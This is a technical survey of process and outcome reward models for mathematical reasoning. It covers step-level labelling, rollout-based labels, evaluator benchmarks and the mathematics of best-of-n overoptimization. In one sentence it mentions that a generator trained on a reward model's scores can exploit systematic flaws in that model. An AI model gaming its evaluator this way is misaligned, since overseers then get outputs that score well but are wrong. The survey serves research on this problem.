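Final-answer labels reward bad reasoning that reaches the right number, and they don't show where a wrong solution failed. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that not knowing where the error is matters most on hard problems. Nearly every attempt at a hard problem contains an error, so labeling another attempt wrong teaches the model little.

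### Learning from labeled steps

A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from a label on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared PRMs with outcome reward models (ORMs) on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was false or that would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Every step before the mark counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations, the researchers had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Because this was so little data, they started the PRM from the trained ORM.

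The generator wrote 96 solutions per problem. For the two reward models, the system took a score-weighted vote and returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

| Selection method | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The last column covers only problems with a correct final answer. The gap between ORM and PRM on these problems is well within the disagreement among annotators, so step labels added very little.

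Uesato and colleagues found a likely reason. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the answer. The scores also helped in deciding when to answer. When the PRM-based system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%.

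Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with a GPT-4-based generator, far more labels and the harder MATH dataset of competition problems. Their labelers called a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made none, and negative otherwise. In almost all of the data, they stopped labeling a solution at its first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To get enough problems, the researchers moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into training. The remaining 500 became the MATH-500 test set.

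In each of ten rounds, the researchers sampled new solutions, scored them with the current PRM, and sent labelers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers rather than a random selection. They then retrained the PRM on the new labels. The PRM had scored at least one step wrongly in each of these solutions, so labeling them improved it more than labeling obvious failures would have.

Lightman and colleagues report that best-of-n with 1,860 candidates per problem solved 78.2% of MATH-500 using the PRM and 72.4% using the ORM, compared with 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM's lead widened as the number of candidates grew. But the ORM was trained on a different set of solutions, sampled at random and about ten times as large, so this result alone does not isolate the effect of step labels.

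In a second, cleaner experiment, Lightman and colleagues used the large PRM in place of human labelers and trained small evaluators on identical solutions. Some evaluators were trained on the large PRM's labels for each step, some only on its label for the whole solution, and some only on a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels also beat the final-answer check, and they attribute this to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Labeling was about 2.6 times as efficient when they chose convincing wrong solutions instead of random ones.

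They attribute the earlier tie on GSM8K to the amount of data. In the small-scale experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appeared as their number grew.

### Step labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, especially when labelers need to follow competition mathematics. Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with rollouts. A model that they call the completer continues a prefix $N$ times, and a program compares the final answers $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$. The estimated value of the prefix is the share that match:

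$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[a_j=a^*].$$

If three of eight continuations from a prefix are right, the prefix's value is 3/8 = 0.375. Training on this fraction is called soft labeling. Hard labeling gives the prefix a 1 if any continuation is right, as in this example.

If three of eight rollouts succeed, the estimated success rate has a standard error of about 0.17 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.76. Hard labels, which are 1 if any rollout succeeds and 0 otherwise, can be wrong in either direction. When the completer succeeds from a sound prefix only 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 43% of cases, and the prefix is wrongly labeled 0. If the completer repairs a flawed prefix at the same 10% rate, that prefix is wrongly labeled 1 in 57% of cases. Using more rollouts reduces the first error but increases the second, and with 64 rollouts the flawed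 prefix is labeled 1 almost every time.

This fits what Peiyi Wang and colleagues found when they labeled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer, hard labels matched the human labels 86% of the time at four rollouts, but less often as rollouts were added. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels with more rollouts. Evaluators trained on the two kinds of label still selected solutions about equally well.

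The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight rollouts per step to label about 440,000 solutions. The table gives the accuracy of selecting from 256 solutions generated by DeepSeek-67B.

| Selection method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| Best-of-n, ORM | 92.6% | 45.3% |
| Best-of-n, rollout-trained PRM | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| Vote weighted by the PRM | 92.5% | 48.1% |

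The PRM improves modestly on the ORM, and by more on harder problems. With LLaMA2-70B as the generator, the PRM beat the ORM by 4.1 points on MATH-500. For the LLaMA generators, the rollout labels also worked better than PRM800K's human labels. Peiyi Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to having four times as much data and partly to the human labels describing GPT-4's solutions rather than LLaMA's.

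Labeling every step wastes many rollouts. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead find the first mistake by binary search. They roll out from the middle of a wrong solution, then search the second half if any rollout succeeds and the first half if none does. With 16 steps and eight rollouts per test, this takes 4 × 8 = 32 rollouts instead of 16 × 8 = 128. Their method, OmegaPRM, also stores the rollouts in a tree and reuses them. It prioritizes wrong solutions that branch off from prefixes with a high success rate, for the same reason that Lightman and colleagues looked for convincing mistakes. For the same computation, it produced 75 times as many labels as rolling out from every step.

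The shortcut assumes that later steps can't repair a mistake. If the generator makes an error in step 3 and one continuation from step 8 repairs it, the search treats the first eight steps as correct and looks for the error in the wrong half.

Luo and colleagues trained a PRM on 1.5 million of these labels and used it to weight votes over 64 solutions. Their headline result is that Gemini Pro's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 51% to 69.4%. Most of that gain came from voting, since an unweighted majority vote reached 67.2%, and the PRM added the other 2.2 points. A PRM trained on PRM800K added 0.4 points, and one trained on the Math-Shepherd data added nothing.

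In a separate test of how well evaluators classify individual steps, soft labels gave 70.1% accuracy and hard labels 63.3%. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found the two tied, but they measured which solutions the evaluator selected. An evaluator can become better at judging steps without changing which candidate it ranks first.

### A correct step and a promising prefix

Human annotators and rollouts measure different things. Whether a step is correct depends on the problem and the text. The value of a prefix $x_{1:t}$ also depends on the generator $\pi$ that has to finish it:

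$$V_\pi(x_{1:t})=\Pr\big(\pi\text{ reaches the correct answer}\mid x_{1:t}\big).$$

Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be.

| The prefix ends with | Step correct? | Value for a strong generator | Value for a weak generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small arithmetic slip | No | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| A valid but demanding substitution | Yes | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The strong generator usually corrects the slip. The weak one rarely does, but it is even less likely to complete the substitution. A search that uses the weak generator's values would therefore keep the wrong step and discard the right one.

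Published examples show how rollouts can give misleading labels in both directions. Lightman and colleagues' generator correctly simplified $\tan 100^\circ+4\sin 100^\circ$ to $-\sqrt3$ in about one attempt in a thousand. Eight rollouts from an empty prefix, which contains no mistake, would therefore all fail more than 99% of the time. Uesato and colleagues quote a solution about face masks that states "there are 2 days in a day", but then correctly multiplies by two and gets the right answer of 12. Rollouts from the false statement would probably succeed, so it would receive a good label.

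Value is more useful than correctness for steering a search, because a correct prefix is no help if the generator cannot finish it. Whether to trust a finished proof or explanation, however, depends on its correctness. Human labels mix the two. Lightman and colleagues required progress for a positive label, and Uesato and colleagues counted a dead end as a mistake even if every statement in it was true. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines value and correctness deliberately by adding to each step's own label a discounted credit for whether the completed solution was right.

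Value estimates can also go out of date. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained a PRM for Mistral-7B. At first, best-of-n with this PRM beat majority voting on MATH-500, 37.3% to 35.1%. After they improved the generator with reinforcement learning, best-of-n with the same PRM did worse than voting, 41.1% to 42.3%. They concluded that the PRM was no longer strong enough for the generator. Another possible reason is that the PRM's labels were based on an older model's chances of reaching a correct answer, which no longer matched the new model's.

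### From step scores to a path score

Best-of-n needs one score per candidate, but a PRM gives one per step. The system can use the last step's score, or the minimum, product or average of all the step scores, and this choice can decide which candidate wins. In the example below, path P has one suspicious step, while path Q is longer and slightly doubtful throughout.

| Path | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Average |
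|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Q | Ten steps at 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.88 |

The last score and the product favor P. The minimum and the average favor Q.

If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole path is free of errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) defines the score of a solution this way. As in best-first search, this creates a bias against long paths, which penalizes a generator for writing out its work more fully.

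Multiplying the scores makes less sense when they are value estimates, because each value already takes account of everything before it. Suppose a solution's chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0 as the hard parts are completed. The product is 0.32, although the solution is by then certain to succeed, so the last score is the natural choice.

An average can be high even when one step is fatally wrong, if the other steps are easy. Adding ten trivial lines that each scored 0.99 to P would raise its average from 0.81 to 0.94, putting it ahead of Q. Extra lines can never raise the minimum or the product of the scores.

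Whether an evaluator combines step scores by taking their product or their minimum sometimes matters little. Lightman and colleagues tried both, counting neutral steps as either positive or negative, and all four combinations scored between 77.4% and 78.2%. Peiyi Wang and colleagues used the minimum, and Luo and colleagues used the product. A strong evaluator usually gives at least one step of a flawed solution a very low score, which lowers both the product and the minimum.

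### Evaluators that write before they score

A *generative* evaluator writes its verdict as text, whereas the evaluators described so far output numbers directly. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains three versions. The first reads a solution and replies "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. The second gives a verdict on every step and then an overall one. The third writes a short rationale before each verdict, where it can redo a calculation.

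A system can get a graded score from such a model by reading the probability of the token that means "no error", or by sampling several critiques and counting the share that approve. Writing a critique takes far more computation than plain scoring. Lightman and colleagues' PRM grades a whole solution in a single pass, whereas a critic generates text about every step of every candidate. With hundreds of candidates, that computation might be better used for more candidates or a stronger generator.

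A general language model can also act as a critic with only a prompt, as GPT-4 did in Tree of Thoughts. *TextualVerifier* (2025) calls this self-verification when the model checks its own work. Self-verification needs no labels, but the misunderstanding that caused a wrong step can also lead the model to approve it. Opinion on prompted critics has changed as the models have changed. In 2024, Luo and colleagues cited earlier studies that found such critics unsuitable for checking mathematics, but by the end of that year, prompted critics were outperforming many trained PRMs.

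Researchers also mix sources of labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) combines rollout estimates with judgments from a prompted language model, and *R-PRM* (2025) says this reduces the noise in rollout labels. The two sources tend to make different errors. For example, a language model that reads the face-mask solution can object to "2 days in a day", which rollouts would miss. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that more recent work trains step-level evaluators on labels from formal verification tools instead of people.

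### Finding the first wrong step

Best-of-n accuracy measures an evaluator only indirectly, because it also depends on the generator. *ProcessBench* (2024) tests the evaluator alone. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from school level to olympiad level, with human annotations of the first wrong step. The evaluator has to name that step or report that there isn't one. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions, $a_f$, and on sound ones, $a_s$:

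$$F_1=\frac{2\,a_f\,a_s}{a_f+a_s}.$$

An evaluator that approves everything has $a_s=1$ and $a_f=0$, so it scores zero. One that passes 90% of sound solutions but locates only 40% of errors scores 0.55.

Half of the solutions in the set have correct final answers. Among these, the share that annotators marked as having at least one wrong step rises steeply as the problems get harder.

| Source of the problems | Right answers with a wrong step |
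|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% |
| MATH | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% |

No generator stood out as worse than the others. On GSM8K, a final-answer label is a good substitute for judging the reasoning, which supports Uesato and colleagues' explanation of why their ORM did so well. On the hardest set, about half of the solutions that final-answer labels would mark as correct contain a mistake. An ORM trained on such labels learns to reward these flawed solutions, and best-of-n accuracy doesn't reveal the problem if it is also based only on final answers.

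*From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) summarizes early tests in which most existing PRMs did badly on problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, often worse than general models prompted to criticize each step. They also did worse than a PRM that the benchmark's creators had fine-tuned on PRM800K. The best open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, found errors about as well as GPT-4o but less well than o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model. All of these models are now old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

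Process reward models (PRMs) still depend on good step labels. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low on ProcessBench. The paper's proposed method improved on an ordinary supervised PRM by 9.2%, and on the MATH portion it beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an open evaluator, by 4.2%. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale step supervision, was the strongest overall.

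ProcessBench scores depend on a cutoff, which best-of-n does not use. The 2026 experiment treats the first step with a score below 0.5 as the error. An evaluator that gave sound steps 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6 would never flag an error, yet it would rank candidates perfectly. Lightman and colleagues found that, in practice, their large PRM leaned towards positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative.

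In its survey of the field, *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, a test that labels steps with specific error types under the headings of simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. A language model introduced the errors by altering solutions, and people then checked them. This controls the type of error well, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those a generator makes by itself. MR-Ben tests whether evaluators can find mistakes in seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and code.

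### Unfamiliar problems and selected candidates

Lightman and colleagues also tested their evaluators on 234 questions from recent American exams that were too new to be in the models' training data. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each question.

| Exam | ORM | PRM | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
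| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |

The PRM did better than voting on all four tests. The ORM did worse than voting on every AP exam and better only on the AMC, whose competition problems most resemble its training data. Testing the ORM only on MATH would not have revealed this weakness.

General reward models score chat responses as well as mathematics. Their benchmarks mostly measure accuracy, meaning how often the model scores a better response above a worse one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares these accuracies with the same models' results in best-of-n selection. Among nine strong reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score, 49.8, also had the lowest best-of-n result, 48.0. Among the other eight, a higher benchmark score did not always mean a better best-of-n result. The top scorer on the benchmark, at 68.5, reached 52.4 with best-of-n, while models with benchmark scores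 of 60.0 and 58.9 reached 53.6 and 53.0. The rank correlation across the nine, calculated from their scores on both measures, is about 0.6.

The link between benchmark accuracy and best-of-n results can be weaker for tastes that differ from person to person. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 between its own accuracy ranking and best-of-n results, and 0.09 for two older personalized benchmarks. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, it scored 0.92, against 0.66 and 0.70 for the older benchmarks. Such a benchmark may therefore help find a good reward model even if it orders the rest badly.

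Part of the gap comes from the candidates. A benchmark usually contains ordinary samples, but best-of-n returns the highest-scoring candidate out of many. Suppose an evaluator approves every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 99% of the approved solutions are correct. If the generator is right once in a thousand attempts, as with the tangent problem, the evaluator will approve about two correct solutions and 19 wrong ones out of 1,860 candidates. In both cases, it judges at least 99% of ordinary samples correctly.

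Lightman and colleagues' PRM ranked a correct solution to the tangent problem first among 1,860. They chose that example to show the PRM at its best, but hardly any of the wrong solutions to that problem can have scored as high. The PRM failed to catch errors on other problems. In one, Alice and Bob each start with a bag containing one ball of each of the same five colors. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the bags end up the same. The generator counted five ways for this to happen instead of ten, because it overlooked that Bob's bag holds two balls of the matching color after Alice's move. The PRM accepted the resulting answer of 1/6, when the correct answer is 1/3. Selection by score tends to leave in mistakes like this one, a plausible sentence in an otherwise careful solution.

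An evaluator's weaknesses become more apparent when it chooses from more candidates. On the easiest fifth of MATH problems, Lightman and colleagues' ORM became slightly less accurate as the number of candidates grew, while the PRM held steady on the same candidates. In the GSM8K experiments by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 7-billion-parameter evaluators got worse with more candidates, while 70-billion-parameter ones kept improving. When a small evaluator selected among a large generator's solutions, the result was worse than majority voting. Training a generator directly on a PRM's scores optimizes against the PRM even more strongly than selection does, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that the generator can then exploit systematic flaws in the PRM.

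One remedy is to train and test evaluators on the wrong solutions that rank highest during selection. Lightman and colleagues did this by labeling convincing wrong solutions, which, along with the step labels, may partly explain why their PRM stayed steady in large pools. In small-scale experiments, they also tried using new labels as they came in to retrain the model that selected these solutions. The retraining was unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting evaluators were no better than those trained with a fixed selector.

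## What mathematics shows about selecting by an imperfect score

Mathematics can separate two questions about selection by score. The first is how far selection moves the output from what the generator would normally write, and the second is how good the evaluator's top-ranked candidates actually are.

### How far best-of-n moves the output

For any output, let $u$ be the share of the generator's samples that score lower. A single sample is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ samples falls below $u$ only if all $n$ do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Its density is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single sample, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

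$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step holds because the remaining integral equals $-1/n$. The divergence is 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. The formula doesn't depend on the evaluator's accuracy, so an evaluator that gave each text a fixed but meaningless number would produce the same divergence.

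*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. The derivation above assumes that no two samples tie, but a likely output can appear several times in one pool. In the paper's simplest example, a generator writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an evaluator scores 1 higher. Best-of-n returns 1 with probability $1-2^{-n}$, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. In general, once the pool is so large that it nearly always contains the top-scoring output, the divergence levels off at $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the generator's probability of writing that output.

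The formula is accurate when candidates rarely repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no output has a probability above $\delta$, the error with $n$ candidates is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. When $\delta$ is one in a million, the error is at most 0.02 nats out of 3.6 for 100 candidates, and at most 2 nats out of 5.9 for 1,000.

In reasoning tasks, the divergence formula is usually accurate for whole solutions, because a generator rarely writes the same long solution twice. It can overstate the divergence for final answers, which repeat often. If the generator is right half the time and the evaluator always picks a right answer, the distribution of selected answers diverges from the generator's by only 0.69 nats, however many candidates the system draws.

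Beirami and colleagues also bound the *win rate*, the probability that the selected output outscores a fresh sample. It is at most $n/(n+1)$, or 94% for 16 candidates, because the $n$ candidates and the fresh sample are all equally likely to be the best. This win rate is measured with the same evaluator that selects the output, so a high value is not evidence that the true reward has risen.

### The winner's curse

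The simplest model of an imperfect evaluator is score = quality + noise, where the noise is random. A candidate can get the top score because it is good, because noise raised its score, or both, and the top score usually overstates the candidate's quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value.

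Suppose quality and noise are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviations $\tau$ and $\sigma$. The expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb E[\text{quality}\mid s]=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,s .$$

If $\tau=\sigma=1$, a candidate's expected quality is half its score. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates has an expected score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 4.58 and 2.29. A larger pool therefore gives better answers on average, even though their scores overestimate their quality by more.

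So noise alone does not produce overoptimization. What matters is how true reward varies with score. Let $g(u)$ be the expected true reward of outputs at score percentile $u$. The expected true reward of best-of-n is

$$R(n)=\int_0^1 g(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du .$$

A larger $n$ moves weight towards the highest percentiles. If $g$ never falls as the score rises, $R$ never falls as $n$ grows. Extra candidates can therefore do harm only if some group of high-scoring outputs is worse, on average, than outputs with lower scores.

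### An evaluator that fails at the top

This can happen with an evaluator that looks reasonable. As an invented example, suppose 30% of candidates are correct, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The other 70% are wrong, and their scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Correct solutions score higher on average, and a random correct solution outscores a random wrong one 67% of the time. But the scores of wrong solutions are more spread out, so at high enough scores, wrong solutions outnumber correct ones despite their lower mean.

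| Score | Share of candidates with that score that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 34% |
| 1.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 26% |
| 4 | 7% |

A correct solution has to be three standard deviations above its mean to score 4, while a wrong one has to be only two above its own. Candidates that score about 1.33 are the most likely to be correct, but best-of-n rejects them whenever the pool contains a higher score. Integrating over the two score distributions gives the accuracy of best-of-n.

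| Candidates | At least one is correct | Best-of-n is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 37% |
| 3 | 66% | 38% |
| 8 | 94% | 31% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 22% |
| 64 | Nearly 100% | 6% |

Accuracy peaks at three candidates, and from nine onwards best-of-n does worse than a single sample. This decline doesn't show up in coverage or the winner's expected score, which both rise throughout, or in pairwise accuracy, which stays at 67% for every pool size. A checker that can only accept or reject has no such upper tail, and its false positives limit accuracy rather than making it collapse.

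Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, develop this idea into a general theory. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score among the correct candidates beats the highest among the wrong ones. For normal scores with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the maximum of a large sample grows roughly as $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. The means matter most in small pools, and the standard deviations take over in large ones. If correct candidates have the higher mean $\mu_c$ but wrong ones have the larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$, the two maxima meet at about

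$$n^\star=\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

For the invented example, this gives $n^\star = 1.6$, while the true peak is at 3. Yano and colleagues describe $n^\star$ as a rough scale and don't claim it is the exact optimum. $n^\star$ is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. If the wrong candidates had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead of 2, $n^\star$ would be about 3,000, and few people would sample enough candidates to see the decline. With equal standard deviations there is no decline, and accuracy approaches 100%.

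Accuracy approaches its limit slowly, though. With an ideal selector, the failure probability shrinks like $e^{-np}$, where $n$ is the number of candidates and $p$ is the generator's accuracy on one attempt. If the scores of correct and incorrect answers are normally distributed with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the corresponding factor in the theory is $e^{-(\Delta/\sigma)\sqrt{2\ln n}}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their mean scores. For $\Delta=\sigma$, going from 16 candidates to 1,000 reduces that factor only fourfold. An evaluator can therefore be safe to use with a large pool even though most of the extra samples are wasted.

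The theory also covers distributions with heavier tails than the normal, where extreme scores are more common. Extreme scores alone don't cause a decline, because more sampling keeps helping if the scores of correct candidates have the heavier tail.

Yano and colleagues then examined real scores from six reward models that rank well on RewardBench 2. The models scored an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and generator, drawn from school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. Correct responses had higher mean scores, and wrong responses often had the larger variance, as in the invented example. This makes a decline in accuracy with more candidates plausible but doesn't prove one, because real scores are only approximately normal and the theory depends on the extreme tail, where the fit is hardest to check. Measured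 accuracy did fall with more candidates for some combinations, while for others it rose slowly or leveled off.

They also turn the formula into a stopping rule that needs no answer key. As scores come in, the system fits two normal curves to them and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct candidates. If the other curve is wider, sampling stops once the pool reaches the estimated $n^\star$, but never before 32 candidates. With the reward model most prone to hacking, the rule beat plain best-of-n on problems where accuracy declined, with far fewer samples. It didn't raise accuracy on the other problems.

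The 32-candidate minimum limits the protection. In the invented example, even with a perfect fit, the search would not stop until 32 candidates, by which point accuracy has fallen to 13%. The rule also fails if wrong solutions have the higher average score, because it then treats them as the correct ones. Yano and colleagues found this rare in their data.

### One peak or several

Khalaf and colleagues describe the same rise and fall for any method with a parameter that controls how strongly it selects, such as the number of candidates in best-of-n. They call the value at which overoptimization begins the *hacking threshold*.

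They distinguish four regimes, which correspond to the four cases in Yano and colleagues' theory. The last column gives the conditions for normal scores, leaving out borderline cases.

| First extra candidates | Very many candidates | Name in Khalaf and colleagues | Scores of correct candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | Monotonic improvement | Higher mean, larger spread |
| Help | Harm | Reward hacking | Higher mean, smaller spread |
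| Harm | Help | Reward grokking | Lower mean, larger spread |
| Harm | Harm | Immediate decline | Lower mean, smaller spread |

Their central theorem is that, as the setting increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. A search for the best setting could then stop at the first peak. The theorem assumes that increasing the setting shifts probability steadily towards higher scores, as it does in best-of-n. To simplify the mathematics, they replace scores with percentiles, as in the derivation of the KL formula.

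As stated, the theorem applies to any true reward that is bounded and never negative, and that is too broad. Suppose outputs are bad below the median score, good from there to the 90th percentile, bad up to the 99.9th, and good above it. An evaluator might produce this pattern if it overrates one kind of flawed solution but gives the rare flawless one an even higher score. Best-of-n then returns a good output with probability

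$$0.9^n-0.5^n+1-0.999^n ,$$

which is 40% for one candidate, 61% for three, 5% for 45 and 63% for 1,000. The curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the theorem's conclusion does hold if the true reward changes direction at most once as the score rises, as it does in the two-curve example. Whether a real evaluator meets that condition is an empirical question.

Khalaf and colleagues examine two gentler alternatives to best-of-n. *Soft best-of-n* draws $n$ candidates and picks candidate $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s_i}$, where $s_i$ is its score. At $\lambda=0$ every candidate has the same chance, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches best-of-n. With scores of 1, 2 and 4 and $\lambda=1$, the chances are 4%, 11% and 84%. The operator can therefore draw a large pool without always taking the highest-scoring candidate, but has to tune $\lambda$ as well as $n$.

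*Best-of-Poisson* has only one setting. The system draws the number of candidates at random, as one plus a Poisson variable with mean $\mu$, and returns the best of them. The density of the winner's percentile is

$$q_\mu(u)=(\mu u+1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)} .$$

Best-of-Poisson is attractive because it comes very close to the theoretical optimum for raising the proxy score at a given divergence. That optimum multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{\lambda s}$ and rescales, which is impractical to compute for a language model. At the same average proxy score, Best-of-Poisson exceeds the optimal divergence by at most 0.007 nats. This efficiency applies only to the proxy score. If the evaluator is unreliable among the highest-scoring outputs, the true quality of the selected outputs peaks and then declines as selection gets stronger, as it does with best-of-n.

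To find the right setting, Khalaf and colleagues propose *HedgeTune*. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true rewards, for example from a stronger model that is too expensive to run on every query. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and looks for the setting at which the slope of the true reward is zero. For best-of-n, that is the $n$ that solves

$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0 .$$

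In soft best-of-n, the curve of average true reward against $\lambda$ has zero slope where true reward and score have zero covariance among the outputs the system would select. Raising $\lambda$ further would then increase scores, but higher scores would no longer go with better outputs. If the curve turns more than once, a zero slope may mark a trough or the lower of two peaks, so it makes sense to plot the whole curve before choosing $\lambda$.

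Khalaf and colleagues tested this in two settings. In the first, they took 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and reversed the relation between proxy score and true reward among the highest-scoring ones. When only the top 5% were misleading, tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates. In the second, they followed a design by Leo Gao and colleagues in which a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. They trained small proxies on its preferences, some with a quarter of the labels flipped, and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With several proxies, true reward clearly peaked and then declined, and tuning avoided the decline. When a proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which does not use the proxy.

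In both tests, HedgeTune has access to the true reward on a large sample of outputs, which an ordinary user does not have. It can find the best way to use an existing evaluator on familiar kinds of prompts, but it still applies a single setting to prompts with very different thresholds.

### What an average error can hide

The models so far describe how scores are distributed. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what follows from knowing only the evaluator's average error. They define $\varepsilon^2$ as the mean squared difference between proxy score and true reward over the generator's ordinary outputs. The other quantity they need is the *coverage coefficient*, which measures how rarely the generator $\pi$ writes the kind of output one wants. If $\pi^*$ is the distribution of wanted outputs,

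$$C=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

If we want the generator's correct outputs in the same relative proportions as it produces them, $C = 1/p$, so a generator that is right once in 100 attempts has $C = 100$.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit that applies to every selection method, however many samples it uses. For any $C$ of at least 16 (up to the largest value the generator allows), there is some combination of evaluator and true reward for which the method falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

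$$\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $C=100$ and $\varepsilon^2=0.01$, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator that gives every output a score of zero shows why such a limit has to exist. If 1% of outputs are correct, the evaluator is wrong about only that 1%, so its mean squared error is just 0.01, yet it is useless for selection. A small average error therefore guarantees less on harder problems, where fewer outputs are correct.

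For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

for rewards between 0 and 1, provided that $n$ is somewhat larger than $C$. The first term is the risk that the pool lacks a good enough output, and it shrinks as the pool grows. The second comes from the fact that best-of-n multiplies the probability of any output by at most $n$. The mean squared error among selected outputs is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and a typical error at most the square root of that. The worst case occurs when all the error sits in rare outputs that the evaluator overrates, and Huang and colleagues construct cases in which best-of-n really does suffer about this much.

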